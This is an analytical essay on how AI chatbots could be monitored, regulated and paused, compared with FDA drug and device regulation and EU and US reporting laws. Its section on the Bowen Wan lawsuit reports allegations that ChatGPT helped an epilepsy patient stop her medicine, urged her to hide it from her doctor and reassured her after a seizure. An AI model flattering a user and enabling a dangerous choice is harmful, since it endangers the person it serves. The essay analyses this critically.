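In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how often users show signs of crisis. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people and 0.07% was roughly 560,000.

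These are counts of distress among users, and they don't show whether ChatGPT caused it. About 5% of American adults report in government surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and that its estimates could change as its methods did.

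The figures would be much more useful as a monthly series, broken down by age group and model version. Outsiders could then check whether the share of users in crisis jumped after an update and fell when OpenAI reversed it, which a single set of figures doesn't allow. In difficult test conversations about suicide, OpenAI rated 91% of the updated model's replies as meeting its standards, against 77% for the previous version, but it did not publish matching evidence about what happened to users.

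OpenAI said in January 2026 that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). It has since said that more than 300 million do so each week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. At that scale, bad advice on medicines would reach thousands of people even if it were very rare.

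### The death of Bowen Wan

Proving that a product harmed a particular person is different from proving that it harms some of its users. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 27 October. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) describes the complaint in detail.

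Amazon had told Wan in November 2025 that she would lose her job, and she worried that her medicine, lamotrigine, was affecting her speech in interviews. In January she asked ChatGPT about cutting her daily dose of 400 milligrams. It first recommended medical supervision but then, the complaint alleges, drew up a plan to stop the drug in about 25 days. Her parents say it also advised her to hide the change from a doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed it. When she described confusion and missing time, it allegedly attributed them to her brain adjusting. On 9 February she reported a seizure and difficulty speaking, and according to the complaint it encouraged her to continue the plan. On 11 February she mentioned head pain, which it allegedly told her was not dangerous. The medical examiner estimated that she died on 12 February.

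The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), the newspaper counted at least 158 times when she expressed concern about the reduction.

OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care, that Wan had used an older model, and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. OpenAI had announced on 29 January that it would retire the model, GPT-4o, and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after Wan's estimated death, so the removal was not a response to her death. The company had not answered the complaint in court when the IBTimes UK articles appeared, and the allegations remain unproven.

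The family has to prove that ChatGPT's advice led Wan to stop her medicine and that stopping it killed her. The examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which kills roughly one adult with epilepsy in a thousand each year. If 0.7% of 100 million chatbot users have epilepsy, about 700 of them would die this way every year whatever the chatbot told them. So a ChatGPT user's death from it is weak evidence that the chatbot was responsible. The evidence about Wan herself is stronger. The lamotrigine level in her blood after death was about a fifth of the lower end of the effective range, she had reported a seizure three days earlier, and uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk factor for this kind of death.

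The link between the chatbot and her decision is harder to judge. She had her own reason to stop and might have stopped anyway. But someone who raises worries 158 times is plainly undecided, and a different answer on any of those occasions might have sent her back to her doctor. The transcript can show what ChatGPT wrote and what she did next, but no evidence can show what she would have done without the chatbot.

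### Prasad's objection

Vinay Prasad, a former FDA official who oversaw vaccines, thinks that lawsuits like this one blame a tool for its user's choices. He argues that working out how to reduce a 400-milligram dose takes only a calculator, and that blocking such requests would not help much. A user could tell the chatbot that she was cutting down on caffeine, give the size of her pill as the size of a cup, and get the same schedule. He also asks where liability would end, and whether a family could sue if a chatbot helped somebody come off a blood-pressure drug and the person had a stroke. Prasad acknowledges that he had read neither the full transcript nor the autopsy.

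He is right about the arithmetic. The drug's American label advises reducing the dose over at least two weeks when a patient stops, so a 25-day schedule was not unusually fast. Wan's neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, objected instead to withdrawing a treatment that was controlling her seizures. The caffeine trick would also fail for the most serious allegations. A calculator does not tell its user to keep a plan from her doctor, and a chatbot responding to what appeared to be questions about coffee would have had no reason to explain away a seizure. If the complaint describes the messages accurately, the danger came mainly from weeks of reassurance.

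It is harder to show that a product caused a particular user's illness. If a product multiplies a risk by a factor R, the share of cases among its users that would not have happened without it is (R − 1)/R. In a US civil court, a plaintiff usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, which on statistics alone requires R to be above 2. In the placebo trial of Vioxx, R was 1.9, so the share was about 48%. A typical patient who had a heart attack on Vioxx therefore fell just short of that standard on statistics alone, although the drug had probably harmed tens of thousands of people. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims, without admitting fault.

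A hypothetical chatbot that raises suicides by 5% would be responsible for less than 5% of the total. It would be killing 500 people a year, but hardly any family could win a lawsuit on statistics alone. A family could still win with evidence specific to their case, and chatbots usually leave more of it than pills do because the conversation is saved.

That makes courts a poor substitute for monitoring. They are more likely to catch a case like Wan's, in which the messages set out each step, than a small rise in a common harm. Court cases are also slow and may concern products that are no longer available. Wan's parents sued more than eight months after her death. In the fatal overdose suit that Insurance Journal described, OpenAI gave a similar reply about an older version.

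The cause of harm is less clear in other claims than in Wan's. According to Business Standard, Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT's advice about dizziness discouraged him from seeking care before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a suit by David Rosenthal, who says the chatbot helped him choose medicines and doses before he went into hospital with mental health problems. People also suffer blood clots and mental breakdowns without consulting a chatbot, so each court will have to decide whether the advice changed the outcome.

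### Medical devices that use AI

Makers of AI medical devices already have to report injuries to the FDA, so these devices show what monitoring can achieve when a reporting system exists. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the FDA's accountability for AI devices as strong, partly because the agency publishes those reports in a database called MAUDE. The TruDi Navigation System case shows how much an investigator can learn from them.

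TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it was adding machine learning. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about the device before then, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 afterwards. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly misled the surgeon about where an instrument was inside the patient's head. Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery have sued.

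The yearly rate of reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight reports in three years to a hundred in four. But the reports do not include how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. If sales had also grown ninefold, the rate of trouble per operation might not have changed. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems once they knew that the device used AI. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

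Facts that the company or its hospitals ought to have could settle both sides' claims: the number of operations with each version of the software, whether the AI feature was on, and how far the displayed position was from the true one. A drug regulator with a signal this strong would ask for a controlled study. One of the suits alleges that the device was arguably safer before the change, and comparing the two versions would test that.

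Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale found 182 recalls involving 60 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. According to Reuters, 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, which the researchers noted was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that some faults were there from the start and that more testing before sale might have caught them. It doesn't show that the devices hurt patients, because a recall can be a software correction that prevents an injury. A company that checks its product carefully will also find more faults to correct.

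Regulators also need enough staff to review the reports. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency had lost key staff and was struggling to keep pace with AI devices. A spokesperson for its parent department said that it was trying to increase its capacity.

### Who has to report harm from AI

No American law requires the maker of a general chatbot to tell a regulator about every death the chatbot may have contributed to. The European Union and two American states have written reporting rules for AI, but their definitions of an incident differ greatly. The first row of the table shows the drug rule for comparison.

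| Rule | Who reports | What | How fast | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for approved drugs | The drug's maker | Any event that is serious and absent from the label, whatever its cause | 15 days | Now |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Since August 2026 on paper, but the rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
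| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Much the same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | Now |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", which mostly concern catastrophic risk, stolen models or loss of control | 15 days; 24 hours if death is imminent | Since January 2026 |
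| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, on California's pattern | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that a link is reasonably likely. The FDA's reporting rule for drugs on sale does not require a causal link. This difference matters because finding signals of harm depends on receiving reports of cases that nobody can explain. If Merck had reported only the heart attacks it thought Vioxx had probably caused, it would have reported very few.

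Article 73 requires the provider to investigate each incident. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. Such a rule would matter in a case like Wan's, where experts may want to ask the same version of GPT-4o her questions and see how often it gives the same advice.

The duty covers few chatbots, though, because it applies to high-risk systems. These include software for hiring and for controlling infrastructure, but generally not chatbots that people use for company. Providers of AI medical devices report deaths and injuries under device law instead. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the starting date of Article 73 (Council of the EU,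 2026), so the reporting duty formally applies before the rules that define high-risk systems do. The EU's AI Office will receive the reports when one company makes both the model and the product built on it (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

A separate duty, in Article 55, applies more directly to ChatGPT. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. Signatories must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, if it led to the death or they suspect with reasonable likelihood that it did. They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, which expressly includes mental health. They must also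 look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research, and help users and other companies report them.

If a death like Wan's happened in France and the provider had signed the code, the provider would probably have to report it within days of learning of it. It would have to update the report at least every four weeks until it had taken corrective measures, and file a final one within 60 days after that. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, the same protection that drug makers have in the United States. The main gap is that a companion bot built on a small model would fall outside both European duties.

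The American state laws target disasters. California's covers harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. One user's suicide or fatal seizure would not normally qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares the reporting deadlines, which are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

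New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. It kept the shorter deadline but cut the maximum fines to a tenth, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, but they cannot sue under the law, according to IRMI. A report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. These details would not let an analyst compare products, but so few incidents are expected that the office receiving the reports will probably investigate each one.

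SB 243, California's separate law for companion bots, comes closer to addressing the harms that worry families. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The figure will be hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in distress and when a company gets better at noticing them. Adding the number of users, their hours of use, and any deaths or hospital stays the company knows of to these reports would give researchers a basis for comparison.

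## What should trigger a pause, and when it should end

A regulator often has to decide whether a product stays on sale before anyone has proved that it causes harm. American drug law lets the government stop a trial and, in an emergency, suspend an approved medicine. But companies remove most unsafe medicines themselves, usually because the FDA has asked them to.

### Stopping a trial

When the FDA puts a trial on clinical hold because the risks look unreasonable or unclear, the researchers cannot enrol new participants. They normally take current participants off the drug unless the FDA lets someone continue for safety reasons.

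Before imposing a hold, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the company. The FDA says this resolves most potential holds, especially when the concern is that doctors aren't monitoring patients closely enough. If the agency imposes a hold, the company must address every issue that led to it, and the FDA must then reply within 30 days.

A hold on a drug trial usually does the public little harm, because few people are taking the drug and nobody yet knows whether it works. Stopping an approved drug is harder to justify, since thousands of patients may depend on it.

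### Suspending an approved drug

The Secretary of Health and Human Services may suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The maker then gets an expedited hearing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Imminent hazard to the public health* (1977), a threat can qualify before anyone is injured if it needs correcting at once and should not continue during a hearing.

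The government appears to have used this power on a drug only once, in 1977, against phenformin. This diabetes pill sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the people who developed it. An FDA advisory committee had voted unanimously to recommend removing the drug nine months earlier. Doctors and patients sued to keep it, and Judge Corcoran's ruling, *Memorandum and Order*, lists the criteria the Secretary had used. These were how severe and how likely the harm would be during ordinary withdrawal proceedings, what would happen to patients who had to stop, whether the drug would probably be withdrawn in the end, and whether a milder step would protect people.

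FDA staff estimated that phenformin caused between 0.125 and 2 deaths a year for every 1,000 patients. With about 385,000 Americans taking it, that meant roughly 4 to 60 deaths a month, and ordinary proceedings could last another six to twelve months. Even the lowest estimate was five times the death rate for other widely used drugs known to kill patients who take them properly, so the uncertainty didn't change the decision.

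The judge rejected the argument that only a sudden crisis counts as an imminent hazard. He also accepted the Secretary's 90-day period for patients to switch treatments and an arrangement that let the few patients who needed phenformin keep getting it.

The FDA has a similar power over biological products such as vaccines, and used it in August 2025 against Ixchiq, a vaccine for the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya. The FDA says it recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over in May and lifted it on 6 August with stronger warnings. Nine days later, a new search of its database found four additional serious reports, one of them about a 55-year-old man. On 21 August the agency asked the maker, Valneva, whether it would stop distribution voluntarily. Valneva did not indicate that it would, and the agency suspended the licence the next day.

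Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's vaccine centre, gave the reasons for the suspension in a memo, *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6*. By then the database held 32 serious cases, including three deaths, from more than 50,000 doses. According to the memo, five patients had tested positive for the vaccine's strain of the virus, which made it nearly certain that the vaccine had made them ill.

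The evidence on benefit was weaker. The FDA estimated that 100,000 doses given to people under 65 before a six-month trip to a severe outbreak would prevent 41 hospital stays and cause 485 serious adverse events. But it had received only 21 reports of serious events per 100,000 doses in people under 65. Reports miss many cases, so the true rate was probably higher than 21, but a rate of 30 would still be below the 41 hospital stays prevented, while 485 is far above it. The European Medicines Agency had lifted its temporary restriction on older people six weeks before the suspension. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green noted that the suspension came amid a wider shift in American vaccine policy. Stating the grounds for a pause in advance makes it easier to tell a medical decision from a political one.

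### Why most removals are voluntary

The FDA cannot order recalls of most drugs, though it can order them for medical devices, vaccines, infant formula and controlled substances such as opioids. According to the campaign group Coalition for a Prosperous America, Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug centre, told Congress that the agency could not make a manufacturer promptly recall eye drops that had caused people to lose their sight. The *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March, would extend the recall power to all drugs.

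Companies can and do refuse recall requests. In 2017 the FDA asked the maker of Hyland's teething tablets to recall them after finding too much belladonna, a poisonous plant extract, in some of them. The agency had received more than 400 reports of harm in children, including deaths. The maker had not agreed when Brennan (2017) wrote *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA's Arsenal*, but it recalled the tablets that April.

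The agency's other formal powers are slow if the company resists. In February 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana asked how quickly the FDA could change the rules for dispensing the abortion drug mifepristone if it saw a danger. The FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026) replied that the only interim order available is the Secretary's suspension. The FDA can order a new label warning, but this can take about 90 days. It can also require tighter limits on distribution, but the company may have 120 days to propose them and the agency another 180 to act.

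Withdrawing an approval takes even longer, and *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the drug can stay on sale in the meantime. The FDA needed about two and a half years to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after its maker contested the decision. That was more than four times as long as the agency's review of the drug for approval, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*.

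The FDA asks companies to withdraw drugs voluntarily, as it did in April 2020 with every maker of the heartburn drug ranitidine. Companies usually agree because a public request frightens doctors and patients, continued sales would look bad in a lawsuit, and they will need the agency's approval for their next drug. The FDA also prefers this route, and its *CDER 2007 Update* called voluntary recalls more efficient and effective than going to court.

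In the mid-2000s, the National Academies' *Regulatory Authorities for Drug Safety* described the FDA's strongest tools as largely all-or-nothing. The agency could threaten to withdraw a drug, but the threat meant little if some patients needed that drug. Congress added powers over labels and distribution in 2007. A regulator that could only switch off a general chatbot for hundreds of millions of people would have the same problem, and would probably almost never use that power.

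### Tysabri, the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and Elevidys

Each of these three pauses began as a company's decision or an official recommendation. None was a formal suspension.

| | Tysabri, for multiple sclerosis | Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine | Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 28 February 2005 to mid-2006 | 13 to 23 April 2021 | 22 to 28 July 2025 for patients who can walk; from June 2025, with no return, for those who cannot |
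| Cases at the start | Two brain infections, one fatal; a third case, also fatal, soon came to light | Six unusual blood clots, one fatal | Two deaths from liver failure, and a third after a related gene therapy |
| People exposed | About 3,000 in trials, and thousands more after approval | More than 6.8 million doses | Roughly 900 |
| Who stopped it | The makers, Biogen Idec and Elan | Federal health agencies, by recommendation | The maker, Sarepta, after first refusing |
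| Conditions of return | Registered doctors, clinics and patients; no other multiple sclerosis drug alongside it | A warning about clots | Later, a boxed warning and approval only for patients who can walk |

Tysabri cut relapses by about two-thirds in its main trial. The infection, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, was almost unknown in people with multiple sclerosis, so two cases were enough to suggest that the drug was the cause. While the drug was off the market, researchers examined more than 3,000 people who had taken it in trials. They found no cases beyond the three already known, and estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months. The FDA let sales resume despite that risk because many patients had no equally effective treatment. Hundreds of people have since developed the infection. Later research produced a blood test that separates patients whose risk is about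 1 in 10,000 from those whose risk can exceed 1 in 100.

The Johnson & Johnson pause lasted ten days. The six patients, all women under 50, had clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low count of platelets, which help blood clot. Doctors needed to know quickly because heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. The pause alerted them and prompted more reports. By 23 April, officials knew of 15 cases and three deaths among about 8 million doses. They estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would cause about seven such cases while preventing 297 hospital stays and six deaths from Covid. The balance of benefits and risks was far better for older women.

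A year later, other vaccines were plentiful in the United States, and the FDA restricted this vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take the others. The rate of clots had not changed much, but the benefit of having this vaccine had shrunk.

Companies may resist a pause, as Sarepta did with its gene therapy Elevidys. Two teenage patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it, and in June 2025 Sarepta stopped shipping it for people like them. In July it became public that a 51-year-old man in a trial had died after receiving a different Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same virus to carry genes into cells. On 18 July the FDA put several of the company's trials on hold and asked it to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, arguing that it had seen no new danger in patients who could walk. Three days later it agreed to a pause, saying it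 wanted to preserve its working relationship with the agency.

The FDA then reviewed the death in Brazil of an eight-year-old boy who could walk, and concluded that the therapy had not caused it. On 28 July it recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. The dispute lasted ten days and ended close to Sarepta's original position. But Sarepta was judging its own product, and the short pause gave the FDA time to check the one death that might have proved the company wrong.

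### A drug that stays on sale despite deaths

Clozapine treats schizophrenia but can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Several countries withdrew or restricted it after a group of deaths in Finland in 1975. The FDA still approved it in 1989 because it helped about 30% of a group of patients whom other drugs had failed, compared with 4% on an older drug. Pharmacies could supply it only to patients who had regular blood tests.

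Between 1990 and 1994, 382 of about 99,500 American patients taking clozapine developed the blood disorder, and 12 died. Researchers estimated that roughly 150 would have died without the blood tests. Clozapine also appears to prevent suicides, so taking it off the market would probably have killed more people than it saved. In 2025 the FDA stopped requiring reports of test results because it had decided the requirement prevented too many patients from getting the drug. The warning remains, and the FDA still advises testing.

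In all these cases, officials or companies had to judge how often the harm occurred, whether the product caused it, what good the product did and what patients could use instead. No single death triggered a pause automatically. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the FDA had no set criteria for which safety action to take or when to take it. That allows for judgement but also for delay, as with Vioxx. An AI regulator would start with even less experience and would need some rules for deciding which cases deserve attention.

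### One grave event

Suppose a companion bot has a million users, many of them young, and about 100 of them would die by suicide each year even without the bot. A rule that paused the bot after any user's suicide would probably take effect in its first week and would never let the bot return for long. The same rule would do almost nothing about a small, dangerous bot. If a bot had 1,000 users and doubled their risk of suicide, it would take five years on average for one of them to die by suicide.

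A single event is useful evidence when it almost never happens without the product, like the brain infections after Tysabri. Suicide doesn't meet that condition because it often happens without chatbots, but some chatbot behaviour does meet it. If a teenager dies and the transcript shows that the bot supplied a method of suicide, the maker's safeguard has failed whether or not the bot caused the death. Investigators could send the same messages to the same version hundreds of times, and if the bot often repeats the behaviour, a regulator has good reason to act at once. This trigger would still miss harm that leaves no shocking transcript, such as a user gradually losing friends.

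For the worst dangers, a regulator can't wait for even one harmful event. If it were worried that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it would have to act on test results or a near miss, which the legal definition of an imminent hazard allows.

### A rate above a limit

A regulator could instead count hospital visits among the million users and investigate whenever a month's total exceeded 240, which is 20% above the expected number. Chance alone would push a harmless bot's total over the limit in about one month in 380. A regulator watching 50 similar bots would have one or two false alarms a year, which seems tolerable.

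If the bot raised the risk by 20%, the count would have roughly an even chance of crossing the limit in any month, and an 86% chance within three months. By then the bot would have sent about 120 extra people to hospital. If it raised the risk by only 10%, the chance of a whole year passing without an alarm would be about one in three.

These figures assume that the regulator knows the expected number. If the true number was 220, not 200, because the bot attracts unhappier people than the regulator thought, a harmless bot would cross the limit in about two years out of three. Crossing the limit should therefore start an investigation, and should lead to a pause only if the excess remains when researchers compare users with similar people or with users of the previous version. Rate limits also need large numbers, so they suit popular products and fairly common harms.

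### A failed safeguard

A regulator could also test the product itself. It might require a chatbot to refer simulated users in crisis to help in at least 95% of conversations, and repeat the test after every update. A failed test can trigger a pause before anyone is hurt, and the maker can use the same test to check a fix.

The rate of false alarms depends largely on the number of conversations tested. A bot with a true success rate of 96% would fail a test of 100 conversations about 21% of the time, but a test of 1,000 only about 5% of the time, and running more conversations costs little. Disputes over method would remain, such as OpenAI's complaint that Common Sense Media tested parental alerts before the accounts had finished linking. Missed harms are a greater worry, because a test covers only the faults its designers thought of. A regulator with no test for flattery would have passed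 the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

A pause can cover only the faulty part of a product. If a chatbot fails only in voice conversations, its voice feature could be paused until the company fixes it.

### Failure to report

American drug law lets the government withdraw an approval if the maker repeatedly or deliberately fails to make required reports. An AI law could do the same, since a regulator needs those reports to calculate a rate of harm.

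A pause for missing records works best with a deadline. The company hands over the records by a set date or stops accepting new users until it does. Pausing a product immediately over one late form would punish its users for a clerical error. This trigger would never apply to an honest company with a dangerous bot. Harm reports should not cause an automatic pause, because the company that looked hardest for harm would then be the most likely to have its product paused.

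### Working out whether to pause

An alarm is a reason to ask whether a pause would do more good than harm. In its simplest form, the rule is to pause when

p × H > B + S

where p is the chance that the product really causes the harm, H is the harm it causes in a month if so, B is the harm it prevents in a month, and S is the harm users would suffer from whatever they turned to instead.

Suppose the regulator measures the harms and benefits of the same companion bot in hospital visits for self-harm. It thinks there is a 40% chance that the bot causes 40 extra visits a month, 24 of them among users under 18, who are a fifth of all users. It also estimates that the bot prevents six visits a month by comforting people in distress, and that users who moved to other bots during a pause would have five.

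| Who loses access | Expected harm avoided | Benefit lost | Harm from alternatives | Net visits avoided in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Under-18s only | 9.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Adults only | 6.4 | 5 | 3.5 | −2.1 |
| Everyone, if many move to bots without safeguards | 16 | 6 | 14 | −4 |

A pause for everyone would help, but a pause for under-18s alone would help more, because on these numbers removing the bot from adults does slightly more harm than good. The Elevidys pause ended with a similar division between patients. The last row shows how much the result depends on the alternatives available to users. If they can easily move to an open-weight model running on their own computers, a pause may push them towards something worse that nobody can shut down.

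The table leaves out enjoyment, company and help with everyday problems. Pausing the bot for everyone would take it away from a million people to avoid five hospital visits, or 200,000 people per visit avoided. For under-18s, the figure is about 28,000. These figures alone can't settle whether a pause is a fair exchange, but if a regulator publishes them, others can at least dispute them.

A pause should also be better than the other available remedies, including restoring an earlier version, which drug makers can rarely do. If restoring last month's version would prevent 30 of the 40 extra visits, the expected gain is 12 fewer visits a month with almost no loss to users, which is better than any pause in the table.

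### What a pause can teach

Pausing the bot for adults for one month would lead to an expected 2.1 extra visits, but it could still be worthwhile if it showed whether the bot harms them. Suppose the pause would settle that question. There is a 40% chance that the bot is harmful, in which case keeping it off would prevent a net 7.5 visits in each of the next 11 months, or about 82 in all. The expected benefit of finding out is 40% of that, or about 33 visits. Even if the pause had only a one-in-ten chance of producing an answer, the expected benefit would be about 3.3 visits, more than the 2.1 extra visits from pausing.

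The argument that a pause helps regulators learn about a harm can justify almost any pause, so a regulator should count only the information it could not get with the product still available. Investigators can run old conversations through a copy of the model while people keep using the product, and a pause cuts off new data about its users. The pause of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine was informative mainly because the announcement prompted doctors to look for a particular kind of clot.

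We may learn more about a harm if the product is paused, because the company then has a strong reason to finish its investigation. While the product is still earning money, the company has little reason to hurry.

### When a pause should end

A pause cannot last until the harm is proven gone, because ruling out a rare harm takes a great many users and a paused product has none. The FDA let Tysabri return despite a known, serious risk because it had a fair estimate of how large the risk was and a system for catching new cases early.

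A regulator could ask a chatbot's maker to explain the fault, show that the repaired version passes the test the chatbot had failed, using conversations the maker has not seen, and report agreed signs of harm every week after release. The chatbot could return first to a limited group, as Bernstein suggests for recalled bots. If the maker chose that group at random from its adult users, researchers could compare their wellbeing with that of the users still waiting.

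The regulator should publish these conditions when the pause starts, so that companies don't have to guess what would satisfy it. The Cato Institute complained of this problem after the government made Anthropic suspend its models. The conditions should apply to the product's behaviour, not just one version of it, or a company could end a pause by switching to a new model with the same fault.

Time limits matter because officials get more blame for harm from a product they released than for benefits lost while they hesitated. A pause could lapse after 30 days unless the regulator gave reasons for renewing it. But a company could then wait for it to lapse. The clinical hold rule avoids this by starting the time limit only when the company has fully answered the agency's concerns.

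Users may need time as well. According to Bernstein, adults in intimate relationships with companion bots have been very distressed when a new version changed the bot's personality. A sudden shutdown could be worse, and might most upset the people the pause was meant to protect. The phenformin order gave patients 90 days to switch and let a few continue. A companion bot could stop taking new users and lose its most dangerous features immediately, then close to existing adult users over some weeks, with help finding other support. A bot that was encouraging suicide would have to stop immediately, so its closing screen would need to offer crisis help.

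## Who can order an AI product off the market now

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to have general-purpose AI models removed from the EU market. In the United States, no federal body has a general power to recall a chatbot. Officials there can sometimes stop one through medical-device law, consumer-protection suits or export controls, but only when the facts fit a federal or state law written for another purpose.

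### European powers over models

The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build with them, which it calls AI systems. The European Commission supervises model providers through its AI Office. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Oddly, the Act sets a stricter test for demanding steps to reduce a risk than for recalling a model. Before the Commission can demand such steps, it must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the Union. A recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so recalling a model over late paperwork would be legally risky.

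*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office first asks for documents, then evaluates the model itself, if necessary with access to the source code, and only then requests measures. Before requesting measures, it can hold a formal dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises binding and close the matter. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a company that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge binding decisions and fines in the EU's courts, but doing so does not by itself suspend the decision.

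The Commission has not yet used its power to remove a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has said it still prefers informal talks with providers but may use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

Staffing may also limit the AI Office, which has around 125 employees for all its work, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

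### European powers over finished products

Recalling a model would remove every product built on it, including the harmless ones. For a single dangerous product, the Act has a separate procedure, which national authorities usually run. The European Commission's *Article 79* describes the steps:

1. An authority that has good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups.
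2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority bans or restricts the system in its own country and informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure stands. The period is 30 days for practices that the Act prohibits outright.

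If somebody does object, the Commission decides. The company has a right to be heard and can go to a national court.

The rules differ for ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. In such cases, only the AI Office enforces the Act, with a few exceptions, under the European Commission's *Article 75*. A French authority worried about ChatGPT would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. The national authority would normally remain responsible for a companion bot built on another company's model.

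The bigger obstacle is that the authority has to find that the product breaks a rule, even if the product is dangerous, and few of the Act's rules apply to companion bots. According to a recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial legal database, the procedure is meant for high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that present a risk and break the transparency rules. The high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest and generally do not cover companion bots. The transparency rules require a chatbot to make clear that it is a machine, which most already do.

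The remaining option is the Act's ban on AI that uses purposefully manipulative techniques, or exploits people's vulnerability because of their age or a disability, if the AI distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A bot that begs a lonely 14-year-old not to log off might qualify. The authority would have to show that the begging changed what the child did and that significant harm was likely to follow, so it would again face the problem of proving cause.

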